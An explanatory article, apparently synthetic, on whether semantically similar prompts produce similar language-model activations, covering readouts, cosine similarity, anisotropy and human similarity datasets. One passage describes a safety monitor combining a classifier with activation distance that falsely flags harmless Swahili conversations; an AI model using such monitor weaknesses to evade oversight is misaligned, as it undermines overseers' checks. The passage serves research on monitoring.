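# Do similar prompts have similar internal representations in a language model? Testing the question with a learned similarity measure

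## The question and the parts of a language model it concerns

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. To do this it converts the text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. People can usually tell whether two sentences mean nearly the same thing, and it is an open question whether the vectors for two such sentences also lie close together. Three prompts make the question concrete (a prompt is the text someone gives a model, from a single sentence to a long instruction):

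- Booking: "Can you book me a table for two tonight?"
- Paraphrase: "Please reserve dinner this evening for my partner and me."
- Carpentry: "Can you build me a table for two tonight?"

The paraphrase asks for the same thing as the booking request but shares only the words "for" and "me" with it. The carpentry request keeps eight of the booking request's nine words but asks for a piece of furniture. Most people would group the booking request with its paraphrase. Which two the model represents as closest depends on which of its many vectors we compare and how we compare them.

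### From text to activations

The model first cuts a prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The booking request might come to ten tokens, nine words and a question mark. Each token has a starting vector, its embedding, and these vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026), an article for general readers on looking inside models, describes the two blocks that make up a layer. An attention block moves information between token positions, and an MLP block, a small neural network, processes the information within each position. Each block adds an update to the vector it receives, so at every token position

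vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention update + MLP update.

The model keeps one vector for each position and updates it at every layer. The vector's value at a given layer is called an activation, or internal representation, and usually consists of several thousand numbers.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This is next-token prediction, and a model writes a long answer by repeating it. Hugging Face shows how the prediction develops across the 34 layers of Gemma-3-4b on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Feeding intermediate vectors straight into the output step gives tentative completions such as "been" and "not" at the lower layers. "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The vector at the same position therefore holds quite different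 content at different layers.

Attention also runs in only one direction. Liu and Chu (2026) explain in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* that a mask hides everything to the right of the current position, so each vector contains information only about its own token and the text before it. The booking and carpentry requests both begin with "Can you", so their activations at those two positions are identical in every layer. Their activations can differ at "book" and "build" and at every position after that. Only the final position can draw on the entire prompt, and the model makes its prediction from there.

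### One vector per prompt

Ten tokens in a 34-layer model give 340 activations. The paraphrase, at eleven tokens, gives 374, and nothing determines which of these belongs with which of the 340. Anyone who wants to compare whole prompts has to pick a layer and a readout, the rule that turns the activations of a whole prompt into one vector. Two readouts are common. With h₁, …, h_T for the activations of a prompt's T tokens at the chosen layer, they are

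last-token readout = h_T

averaging readout = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T.

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) apply both to the final layer and leave out padding tokens, which are added only to make prompts the same length.

Both readouts bias the comparison. Averaging inflates the similarity between the booking and carpentry requests, because two of their ten vectors are identical and seven more start from the same embedding. The last-token readout mostly avoids this, but for the booking request and its paraphrase, it compares the vector at a question mark with the vector at a full stop. The model also uses the last token's vector to predict what comes next, which may not require a full summary of the prompt's meaning.

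The choice of layer can completely change which prompts count as similar, so a claim that two prompts are close means little unless it names the layer. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, asked the three-prompt question on a larger scale. They ran 2,048 web texts through 24 models, took the last token's activation at the end of every layer and listed the ten texts closest to each one. For a text about ice climbing, the ten neighbours at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B were all different from the ten at layer 30. The layer-10 neighbours covered a baking show, a court case and American politics, and the only common feature the researchers could find was that many ended by inviting the reader to follow someone on Twitter. Seven of those ten texts were also among the ten closest at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, which a different company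 trained, so the list was not an accident.

### Cosine similarity and Spearman correlation

With one vector per prompt, the usual score for closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The dot product u · v multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. Take u = (2, 1). The vector (4, 2) is twice as long but points the same way, so its cosine with u is 1. For (1, 2), the dot product is 2 + 2 = 4 and both lengths are √5, so the cosine is 4/5 = 0.8. For (−1, 2), the dot product is −2 + 2 = 0, so the vectors are perpendicular and the cosine is 0. The same arithmetic works for vectors with thousands of entries. But a high cosine between activations can be misleading, because activations tend to point in similar directions whatever the text, an effect known as anisotropy.

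For that reason, researchers often ask whether a measure ranks pairs of sentences in the right order, and pay less attention to the scores themselves. Spearman correlation measures the agreement between two rankings. It is 1 when the orders match, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives invented human ratings, from 0 to 5, and invented cosines for five pairs of sentences, with ranks in brackets.

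| Pair | Human rating | Cosine | Rank difference d |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How old is the moon?" / "What is the moon's age?" | 4.9 (1) | 0.96 (1) | 0 |
| Booking / paraphrase | 4.6 (2) | 0.90 (4) | −2 |
| "How do I boil an egg?" / "How do I fry an egg?" | 3.0 (3) | 0.93 (3) | 0 |
| Booking / carpentry | 1.0 (4) | 0.94 (2) | 2 |
| "How do I boil an egg?" / "Who won the election?" | 0.1 (5) | 0.85 (5) | 0 |

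When there are no ties among n pairs, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 8) / (5 × 24) = 0.6.

The cosines all fall between 0.85 and 0.96, but this narrow range does no harm because ρ depends only on their order. The correlation is 0.6 even though the measure rates the booking prompt as more similar to the carpentry prompt than to its own paraphrase. Swapping the cosines of those two pairs would raise ρ to 1. A test meant to separate meaning from wording has to include such pairs on purpose and report their results separately.

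### Three questions that are easy to confuse

**Does raw similarity follow human judgment?** Raw similarity is computed from activations with a fixed formula, such as the cosine, and nothing is fitted to human ratings. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) uses raw similarity to compare models with people on single words, with a cognitive science task in which people judge which of three words belong together.

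*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) comes closest to testing the three prompts, and it also used words. Ait Hou and Hwa took 407 words with several meanings and compared every combination of same or different word and same or different meaning. In all nine models they tried, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, one word in two unrelated senses (a river bank and a savings bank) produced more similar activity than two different words with the same sense. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine was 0.117 for the same word in different senses and 0.076 for different words with the same sense. In GPT-2 this gap shrank with depth but never vanished. Ait Hou and Hwa measured neurons inside the MLP blocks at the position of one word, so their result does not show what happens to the running vector of a whole prompt. It is still a reason to suspect that the carpentry request will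 come out too close.

**Can a trained measure recover human judgment from the activations?** A fixed formula such as cosine can miss information that the activations contain. Suppose that each vector has three entries, the first two reflecting wording and the third reflecting meaning. The booking is (4, 0, 1), the paraphrase is (0, 4, 1) and the carpentry request is (4, 0, −1). The cosine is 0.06 for booking and paraphrase and 0.88 for booking and carpentry. Multiplying the third entry by ten changes these cosines to 0.86 and −0.72, so the paraphrase now ranks as more similar to the booking, in agreement with human judgment. A learned similarity measure, which is a function fitted to labelled pairs while the language model stays unchanged, could learn such a weighting from examples.

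Something like this happens in real models. Ait Hou and Hwa used synonyms to find the directions along which activations mostly carry word identity. Removing 20 of these directions, at most 1% of the total, closed 37–51% of the gap between shared form and shared meaning in GPT-2 and Pythia-1B, and removing 50 reversed the gap. The activations already contained the information about meaning, but exposing it required knowledge from outside the model, in this case the synonyms.

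**How similar are the model's outputs for the two prompts?** This question concerns functional similarity, which doesn't depend on human ratings. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compares a model's answers in word-association tasks with the similarities among the same model's activations.

Prompts that people would call equivalent can produce different activations. Liu and Chu wrapped multiple-choice questions in twelve templates with the same meaning and tracked the activations through the layers. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 to about 70, and the probability of the correct answer varied by template. They did not correct these distances for vector length, so part of the growth may come from longer vectors rather than diverging directions. Their intervention is stronger evidence, because forcing the difference between two prompts' activations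 to zero at one layer made the outputs less sensitive to the wording. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) shows that prompts that state a task as an instruction and prompts that demonstrate it with examples partly share the same attention components, even though the model performs differently on them.

A trained measure might therefore rate the booking and its paraphrase as nearly identical, as every human judge would, even though the model responds to them quite differently. So agreement with people and functional similarity need separate tests.

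### Why interpretability researchers care

Interpretability research studies what happens inside models, and several of its practical methods take for granted that closeness between activations means something.

One use of a model's representations is to search for related cases. The method in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) ranks training documents by how similar they are to an output in the model's own representation. The paper claims only that these documents are similar to the output, not that they caused it. Such searches can return unexpected matches. When Schoenegger and Roth inspected neighbourhoods by hand, they often found examples of a model refusing an unsafe request beside examples of a model stating the cutoff date of its training data. This happened with several methods, including last-token activations. The two kinds of example share no topic, but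 in both the model departs from ordinary task-solving. A researcher looking for prompts about the same subject would count these matches as errors, while one looking for prompts that call for the same kind of response might not.

Closeness can also be used to detect unusual inputs. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, combined a safety classifier with a measure of how far a conversation's activations lie from those of familiar, safe conversations. This raised the share caught from 38.8% to 44.8% on seven kinds of failure absent from the training data. But the combined detector also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, while the classifier alone flagged none. The distance measure had responded to the change of language, which is unrelated to danger. Adding 20 Swahili examples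 to the familiar set reduced the share flagged to 7.6%.

Researchers also use neighbours to predict behaviour. Ho, in *measuring predictability of persona evaluations*, predicted models' yes-or-no answers to questions about their character from their answers to similar questions. Ho found worse neighbours with averaged activations from layer 0 than with a separate model trained to compare texts, and suspected that the crude averaging was the cause. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, got the opposite result when deciding which of several language models should answer a prompt. They used the last token's activation at layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a vector of 3,584 numbers, to look up the 100 nearest prompts with known results. On RouterBench, a collection of benchmarks, this worked better than an encoder trained on text similarity when the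 new prompts came from a benchmark missing from the stored examples. The activations were useful partly because they grouped prompts by answer format, which people asked about meaning would probably ignore. With activations, 99.9% of the neighbours called for the same format as the new prompt, multiple-choice or free-form, against 76.4% with the text encoder.

The proposal is to keep the language model fixed and train a similarity measure on pairs of its activations to predict human similarity ratings. The fewer ratings the measure needs to match people, and the closer it stays to plain cosine similarity, the more directly the activations would seem to express the similarity that people perceive.

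## What people mean when they call two sentences similar

To test whether activations follow human judgment, we need people's ratings of how similar sentences are. Most of the available ratings come from semantic textual similarity (STS), a task in which people or programs score how close two sentences are in meaning. Agirre, Cer and colleagues (2012) ran the first public competition on STS, *SemEval-2012 Task 6*, and defined it as graded equivalence that holds equally in both directions. Entailment, a related notion in which the truth of one sentence guarantees the truth of another, can hold in only one direction. For example, "She bought a car" entails "She bought a vehicle", but not the reverse.

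### The 0 to 5 scale

Raters score each pair from 0 to 5, and each score has a written definition. The example pairs below come from *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017).

| Score | Definition, in short | Example pair |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Same meaning | "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin." / "The bird is bathing in the sink." |
| 4 | Only unimportant details differ | "Two boys are playing a video game." / "Two boys on a couch are playing video games." |
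| 3 | Important information differs or is missing | "He is not a suspect anymore," John said. / John said he is considered a witness but not a suspect. |
| 2 | Not equivalent, some shared details | "They flew into the nest together." / "They flew out of the nest in groups." |
| 1 | Only the topic is the same | "The young lady enjoys listening to the guitar." / "The woman is playing the violin." |
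| 0 | Nothing in common | "A race car driver is driving his car through the mud." / "The black dog is running through the snow." |

Raters would probably give the booking request and its paraphrase a 4 or a 5. The carpentry request is harder to rate. It shares some details with the booking request (two people, tonight), which suggests a 2, but a rater could reasonably argue for a 1.

In 2012 the organisers first rated 200 pairs themselves. They measured agreement with Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores plotted against each other form a rising straight line. Each organiser's scores had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.89 with the average of the others' scores. They then used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to collect five ratings for each pair, paying workers $0.20 to rate five pairs. In every batch they hid one pair they had already rated, and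 they excluded workers whose scores had a correlation below 0.5 with their own. Cer and colleagues also collected five ratings per pair and used the average as the final score.

How much raters agree depends on the kind of text. In *SemEval-2015 Task 2*, Agirre, Banea and colleagues (2015) correlated each rater's scores with the average of the other raters' scores and found 0.85 for image descriptions, 0.82 for headlines and 0.65 for answers from online forums. They then filtered the pairs automatically, partly to keep those with high agreement, and the forum figure rose to 0.74. The published ratings therefore overrepresent pairs on which people agree. Averaging also hides disagreement, because five scores of 3 have the same average as three 5s and two 0s.

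### STS-B and SICK-R

The STS Benchmark, or STS-B, is a selection of 8,628 English sentence pairs from the competitions of 2012 to 2017. Of these, 4,299 come from news, 3,250 from image and video captions, and 1,079 from forums.

SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge) has about 10,000 sentence pairs. Its creators started with captions such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish" and wrote up to three variants of each (Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues, 2014, *SemEval-2014 Task 1*). One variant kept a similar meaning (hunting for food), one contradicted the original (not hunting for fish), and one reused most of the words to describe something else (a fish hunting for a turtle). Ten people rated how related the sentences in each pair were, from 1 to 5, and these ratings are usually called SICK-R.

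The table shows pairs from both datasets. The last column gives each rating on a scale from 0 to 1, so that ratings from the two datasets can be compared.

| Pair | Dataset | Rating | On a 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A cook is making food." / "There is a cook preparing food." | STS-B | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| "There is no boy playing outdoors and there is no man smiling" / "The young boys are playing outdoors and the man is smiling nearby" | SICK | 3.6 | 0.65 |
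| "A girl in water, with goggles and swimming cap." / "A girl in water without goggles or a swimming cap." | STS-B | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| "Two angels are making snow on the lying children" / "Two children are lying in the snow and are making snow angels" | SICK | 2.9 | 0.48 |
| "A dog is carrying a man in a canoe." / "A man is carrying a canoe with a dog." | STS-B | 1.8 | 0.36 |
| "There is no biker jumping in the air" / "A man is jumping into an empty pool" | SICK | 1.6 | 0.15 |

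### Similar in what respect?

The scale distinguishes important details from unimportant ones but leaves each rater to decide which are which. The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought gaps of this kind made similarity almost useless as a concept. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), he argued that any two things have countless properties in common, so calling them similar tells us nothing until we say in what respect. In one of his examples, a bystander at an airport might group suitcases by shape and colour, a passenger by owner and destination, and a pilot by weight, and none of them would be wrong.

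Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *C-STS*, turn this worry into a formula. Suppose that two sentences s₁ and s₂ can be compared in n separate respects c₁, …, cₙ. A rater's overall score is then

similarity(s₁, s₂) = w₁ · sim_c₁(s₁, s₂) + … + wₙ · sim_cₙ(s₁, s₂), with w₁ + … + wₙ = 1.

Each rater uses their own weights, and nobody records them. For example, the booking and carpentry requests might score 0 for the service requested and 5 for the details of number and time. A rater who puts 80% of the weight on the service would rate the pair 1 overall, while one who weights the two equally would rate it 2.5.

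The agreement between raters partly answers Goodman, because strangers with no shared idea of which respects matter would not reach correlations of 0.8 on captions. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner similarly argued in *Respects for Similarity* (1993) that comparing two things itself helps to settle which respects count. But raters agreed less on forum answers, which suggests that people's shared idea of which respects matter is weaker for texts less concrete than captions.

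In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky questioned whether similarity can be treated as a distance. A distance d must be symmetric, d(a, b) = d(b, a), and a detour can never be shorter than the direct route, d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c). But Tversky's participants judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea. The detour rule also looked doubtful, because Jamaica resembles Cuba in geography and Cuba resembled the Soviet Union in politics, but Jamaica and the Soviet Union had little in common. Judgements also depended on context. When people had to pick the country most like Austria, they favoured Sweden if the other options were Poland and Hungary, but Hungary if the other options were Sweden and Norway.

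Tversky proposed to compare sets of features instead of points in a space:

s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A).

Here A and B are the features of a and b, f measures how much a set of features matters, and θ, α and β are weights. Suppose a is "Book a table" and b is "Book a quiet table for two by the window tonight". The sentences share two features (booking, table), and b has four more (quiet, two people, window, tonight). If f counts features, and θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of a to b is 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 1.2, while the similarity of b to a is 2 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.2.

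Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it cannot reproduce asymmetric similarity judgments, whatever the activations contain. A learned measure could, but it cannot learn the asymmetry from STS-B or SICK. Similarity in STS is symmetric by definition. In SICK, half of the raters saw each pair in one order and half in the other, and the published score averages over both, which cancels any asymmetry.

Conditional STS addresses Goodman's objection more directly by stating the respect in which two sentences are compared. Deshpande and colleagues collected 18,908 items, each with two captions, a condition and a similarity score from 1 to 5. For captions describing a windsurfer skimming the water and a surfer riding a wave, the score is 5 under the condition "The base of the object" and 1 under "The way the object is propelled". Three raters scored each item in a sample of 100, and their agreement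 was 0.61 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

People can still disagree about how similar two sentences are when they are told which respect to compare. In *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity*, Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024) rated the dataset's 2,834 validation items again and gave a different score to 55% of them. One condition, "the table", applied to an oak dining table and a coffee table without specifying type, shape or size. Another was the colour of an animal, but one of the captions mentioned no colour. Not every changed score had been wrong, because Tu and colleagues had introduced a rule that conditions with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether two numbers are equal, could receive only 1, 3 or 5. *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (2025) describes a later attempt to fix the conditions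 by having GPT-4o rewrite them, and reports that some sentences and conditions appear in both the training and the test data.

### Negation, swapped roles, opposite requests and translation

Negation lowers human similarity ratings less than its effect on logical meaning would suggest. In the table, the pairs with an added "no" or "without" scored 0.60 and 0.65 on the common scale, higher than both pairs with swapped roles. The pattern holds across SICK, where 92% of the 1,424 contradictory pairs have an average rating of at least 3 out of 5 and none falls in the lowest band, between 1 and 2.

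This is partly because SICK's raters judged relatedness, which is broader than similarity. Cer and colleagues illustrate the difference with "night" and "day", which are highly related but not very similar. A sentence and its denial concern the same people, objects and events, so it makes sense to rate them as highly related. But the swimming pair still averaged 3.0 on the STS scale, which measures equivalence. Its raters seem to have treated the missing goggles and cap as one important difference between otherwise matching scenes.

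Swapping who does what to whom lowers people's similarity ratings more. People rated the canoe pair 1.8, although that pair also changes what is being carried. Four of the five leading systems in the 2017 competition gave it 4.6 or more.

Neither dataset is built around requests, so neither tests pairs such as "Book my usual table" and "Cancel my usual table". The closest comparison is the scale's example for a score of 2, which pairs birds flying into a nest with birds flying out of it. On a relatedness scale, the two table requests might score 4 because they concern the same restaurant, customer and table. A measure trained on relatedness could therefore learn to place opposite instructions close together.

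Most existing scores for the same request in two languages assume that translating a sentence doesn't change its meaning. Cer and colleagues had translators put English sentences into Arabic, Spanish and Turkish, then copied the English ratings over to the translated pairs. One bilingual graduate student scored 250 English–Spanish pairs from machine translation, but nobody rated the other cross-language pairs directly. It would be reasonable to give a faithful translation a 5, but that is a decision about what should count as similar. The Swahili conversations that set off a distance-based safety detector showed that a sentence and its translation need not have similar activations.

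### People rank phrases with almost the same words

Gershman and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Phrase similarity in humans and machines*, studied sentence structure by holding the words almost constant. They gave 25 people 30 phrases such as "A young woman in front of an old man" and asked them to rank four variants of each by similarity in meaning. On average, people ranked the variants in this order, from most to least similar:

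1. Same meaning: "An old man behind a young woman."
2. New preposition: "A young woman behind an old man."
3. Exchanged adjectives: "An old woman in front of a young man."
4. Exchanged nouns: "A young man in front of an old woman."

The gap between the first two was too small to be statistically reliable. All the other gaps were reliable.

Gershman and Tenenbaum explain the order by counting changes to the scene. The original phrase conveys three facts: a woman is in front of a man, the woman is young and the man is old. The four variants change none, one, two and three of these facts. To test the idea, they asked another 20 people to imagine each phrase as a scene and rank the variants by how likely each was to happen next. These rankings correlated at 0.87 with the similarity rankings. This fits the idea that people judge similarity by how much one scene must change to become the other,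 although a correlation cannot establish that they do.

None of the six models in the study reproduced the human ranking. All of them built a phrase vector from word vectors, and the simplest added the word vectors together. Exchanging the nouns doesn't change the sum, so this model puts the variant that people ranked last at a distance of zero from the original.

Training did not solve the problem. Gershman and Tenenbaum fitted a dissimilarity score

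D(i, j) = xᵢ Λ yⱼ,

where xᵢ and yⱼ are the two phrase vectors and Λ is a matrix of weights learned from the human rankings. They tested each pair on weights fitted to all the others. This is an early example of a learned similarity measure, and its failure might look like bad news for the whole approach. But with vectors of 100 numbers, Λ has 10,000 weights, and the experiment supplied only 120 pairs to fit them. Such a shortage of data could defeat a measure even if the vectors held the right information. The two models that did better than chance, the sum and the product, mainly succeeded in placing the first two variants above the last two. Both of the favoured variants contain a new preposition, so a single word could have given the answer away.

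### STS3k varies structure on a larger scale

Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki (2024) extended this approach to 2,800 handwritten sentence pairs in *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning* (*Computational Linguistics*, 2025). They built the dataset, STS3k, because models can score well on older ones by measuring word overlap. For example, averaging word vectors, ignoring word order, gives a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with human ratings on STS-B.

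Of the 2,800 pairs, 1,735 are adversarial, which means that the researchers designed them so that word overlap would be misleading:

- 914 pairs swap two, three or four parts of a sentence, as in "The professor asked the student for help" and the same sentence with professor and student exchanged.
- 679 pairs keep the subject, verb and object but add up to six modifiers to one sentence.
- 71 pairs are paraphrases with few or no words in common.
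- 71 pairs describe opposite situations without using a word such as "not".

The other 1,065 pairs change sentences in more ordinary ways, for example by keeping the verb and replacing everything else.

The ratings came from 501 people, who each scored 110 pairs from 1 to 7, and each pair received about 20 ratings. The instructions did not define any of the points on the scale. People were told to consider both the meanings of the individual words and the overall idea, which encourages some credit for shared vocabulary. The averages were very stable, with a split-half reliability of 0.953, which estimates how well they would match the averages from another group of the same size. Individuals agreed much less, since a reliability of 0.953 with 20 ratings per pair implies a correlation of only about 0.5 between two people's ratings.

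People's similarity ratings depended strongly on structure, falling from about 0.6 when one part of the sentence differed to about 0.4 when four parts had changed places. The ratings also depended somewhat on form. Turning an active sentence into a passive one lowered the rating by about 0.1, although both versions are true in the same circumstances.

Fodor and colleagues compared these ratings with several kinds of model, including transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Each transformer in the table turns a whole sentence into one vector, and the researchers compared these vectors by cosine. VerbNet-CN, their own hybrid, first identifies up to eight roles in each sentence, such as the verb, the one who acts and the one affected. It then averages the word vectors within each role, compares matching roles by cosine and adds up the results, weighting the verb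 by 3, the main participants by 2 and details such as time and place by 0.5. The table shows each model's Spearman correlation with the human ratings.

| Model | Ordinary pairs | Adversarial pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 0.80 | −0.29 | 0.37 |
| SentBERT (transformer) | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| OpenAI embeddings (transformer) | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| DefSent (transformer) | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
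| VerbNet-CN (hybrid) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

The adversarial scores are strong evidence that cosine between these sentence vectors gives too little weight to who does what. They are weaker evidence for the hybrid, because its creators corrected the automatic role labels by hand and the test mostly rearranges the roles that the hybrid compares. On ordinary pairs, the hybrid did worse than plain word averaging. The correlation of −0.29 also reflects the design of the test, which pairs high word overlap with low similarity ratings and vice versa.

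Fodor and colleagues also trained small networks to predict the ratings from pairs of fixed sentence vectors. When they split the pairs at random into training and test sets, the larger networks reached correlations of 0.7 to 0.8. When they trained on ordinary pairs and tested on adversarial ones, networks using transformer vectors failed. Retraining the whole of SentBERT raised its score on the adversarial pairs only to about 0.4. The vectors therefore contained enough information for a learned measure to detect the swaps, but it needed examples of them in its training data. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and most are encoders built to produce sentence vectors, so activations from a current language model may behave differently.

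### Ratings, rankings and forced choices

Asking raters for a number is easy, and new pairs can be added later, but people use scales differently, so one person's 3 may be another's 4. In a forced choice, the rater sees a reference prompt and decides which of two others is closer to it. A rater shown the booking request only has to choose between the paraphrase and the carpentry request, so differences in how people use a scale don't affect the answer. Gershman and Tenenbaum's raters ranked four options in the same way, which gives six comparisons at once. Their rankings don't show whether a change to one phrase matters more than a change to another, because raters never compared variants of different phrases.

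In an odd-one-out triplet, the rater sees three items, none of which is a reference, and removes the one that fits least, as in the word task in *Cat, Rat, Meow*. Removing the carpentry request implies that the booking request and its paraphrase are more similar than either of the other two pairs.

Choices also have drawbacks. They show which match is closer but not how close it is, so the winner may be a near-perfect paraphrase or only the better of two poor matches. The number of possible questions also grows quickly, since 100 prompts form 4,950 pairs but 161,700 triplets. Finally, the third item supplies a context, which Tversky found can change the answer. A researcher can use this by choosing a third item that sets wording against meaning, but it also means that a measure fitted to one selection of triplets may not predict choices in another.

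### From sentences to prompts

A caption describes something, but a prompt usually also contains a request. Two prompts can therefore match in meaning, in the task requested or in the correct answer, and they can match in one of these ways without matching in the others.

| Two prompts | Same meaning? | Same task? | Same correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Who wrote Hamlet?" / "Name the author of Hamlet." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
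| "Translate 'dog' into French." / "Translate 'house' into French." | No | Yes | No |
| "What is 7 + 5?" / "What is 15 − 3?" | No | Both arithmetic | Yes |
| "Summarise this article." / "Translate this article into French." | No | No | No |

Goodman's problem also arises in the third row, where addition and subtraction count as the same task only if the category is as broad as arithmetic. Similarity is even harder to judge when prompts are long. If the article in the last row runs to 2,000 words, the two prompts are almost identical as texts, but the few words that differ determine what the model should do. Raters have had little practice with such cases. The English sentences in the 2017 STS test, for example, averaged 8.7 words.

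Existing ratings mainly cover the first column, and mainly for statements. STS-B draws on news, captions and forum posts. It leaves out the 209 question–question pairs that Cer and colleagues list from the 2016 competition, which are closer to prompts. SICK consists of adapted captions, and Gershman and Tenenbaum's phrases have no verbs. STS3k includes only single-clause statements without pronouns or modal verbs, which rules out "Can you book me a table for two tonight?", a question with a modal verb and two pronouns.

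Conditional STS is the most natural way to cover the second column, because a condition could be "the task requested". Its current conditions mostly concern what a picture shows, such as the type of animal or the number of people. The third column often needs no similarity ratings, because a researcher can check directly whether two arithmetic or factual questions have the same correct answer. But requests to write a poem or plan a holiday have no single correct answer to compare.

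## How to measure the similarity of two activations

Once a researcher has chosen a layer and a readout, each prompt has one vector, and the next step is to turn two vectors into a score. One option is cosine similarity, which divides the dot product of the vectors by both of their lengths. The other usual choices, for vectors u and v with d coordinates, are

dot product: u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d

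Euclidean distance: ‖u − v‖ = √((u₁ − v₁)² + … + (u_d − v_d)²).

Similar vectors have a high dot product, a high cosine or a small distance. But these formulas can give different answers about which of several vectors is most similar to a given one. The table compares three candidates with (2, 1), and each formula ranks a different candidate first.

| Candidate | Dot product | Cosine | Distance |
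|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | **12** | 0.89 | 4.12 |
| (4, 2) | 10 | **1.00** | 2.24 |
| (2, 2) | 6 | 0.95 | **1.00** |

Cosine similarity, Euclidean distance and the dot product can disagree about which activations are similar because each leaves out something different. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so doubling a vector doesn't change its score. Euclidean distance doesn't depend on where the whole collection lies, so adding the same vector to every activation leaves all the distances unchanged. The dot product of u and v doesn't depend on the part of v at right angles to u. If u is (2, 1), for example, the vectors (5, 0), (3, 4) and (4, 2) all score 10. All three formulas also treat the coordinates alike. A difference of 1 counts as much in coordinate 5 as in coordinate 500, even if one reflects the request and the other the punctuation.

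Choosing a formula therefore means assuming that some differences matter and others don't. The model's design can help to justify the choice. In the Llama family of models, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, every block first rescales the vector it receives to a fixed length:

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖.

The block then uses only the direction of h, which is an argument for cosine similarity. Length still has some effect, because the model adds the block's update to the original vector, and the same update changes a long vector's direction less than a short one's.

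### Why unrelated texts can have a cosine near 1

Take a = (100, 1, 0) and b = (100, 0, 1). Their dot product is 10,000 and both have length √10,001, so

cos(a, b) = 10,000 / 10,001 = 0.9999.

If the activations in the whole collection average (100, 0, 0), the 100 doesn't distinguish either text from the average. Subtracting the average leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0. The Euclidean distance is √2 both before and after the subtraction.

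More generally, suppose each activation is a shared offset of length m plus an individual part of length s, and the individual parts are perpendicular to the offset and to one another. The cosine between any two activations is then m² / (m² + s²). An offset only three times as long as the individual parts gives a cosine of 0.9.

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) showed that real activations are anisotropic, meaning that they point in some directions more than others. Ethayarajh described them as occupying a narrow cone. Using sentences from the STS competitions of 2012 to 2016, Ethayarajh measured the average cosine similarity between the activations of randomly chosen words in different contexts. This average would be 0 if the activations pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 by layer 12.

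Part of the offset may come from constants that a model adds regardless of the text. In *How to Dissect a Muppet*, Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022) found that such constants account for up to 23% of the output vector in BERT, an early model built to represent text. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that the offset, measured as the length of the mean vector, grows with depth by a factor of about 11 in GPT-2 (from 35 to 379) and 17 in Gemma-2 (from 25 to 424).

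Recent models differ widely. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) compares random pairs of activations. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares pairs of unrelated questions, and *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compares the last tokens of different prompts.

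| Model | Items compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B | Random activations | 0.99 |
| BLOOM-560M | Random activations | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Unrelated questions | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Unrelated questions | 0.94 |
| Pythia | Last tokens of different prompts | about 0.8 |
| Llama and Mistral | Last tokens of different prompts | about 0.2 |

A cosine of 0.9 between the booking request and its paraphrase would therefore be high for Llama, but in Qwen3-8B it would be lower than the average for random activations. The simplest remedy is to report each cosine relative to the average μ for unrelated pairs. Ethayarajh subtracts μ, and *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* also divides by 1 − μ:

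adjusted cosine = (cos − μ) / (1 − μ).

The adjustment changes a cosine of 0.99 to 0.52 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and to 0.84 in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This makes layers and models easier to compare, but it doesn't change the order of the pairs within a layer, so it cannot improve a Spearman correlation with human ratings.

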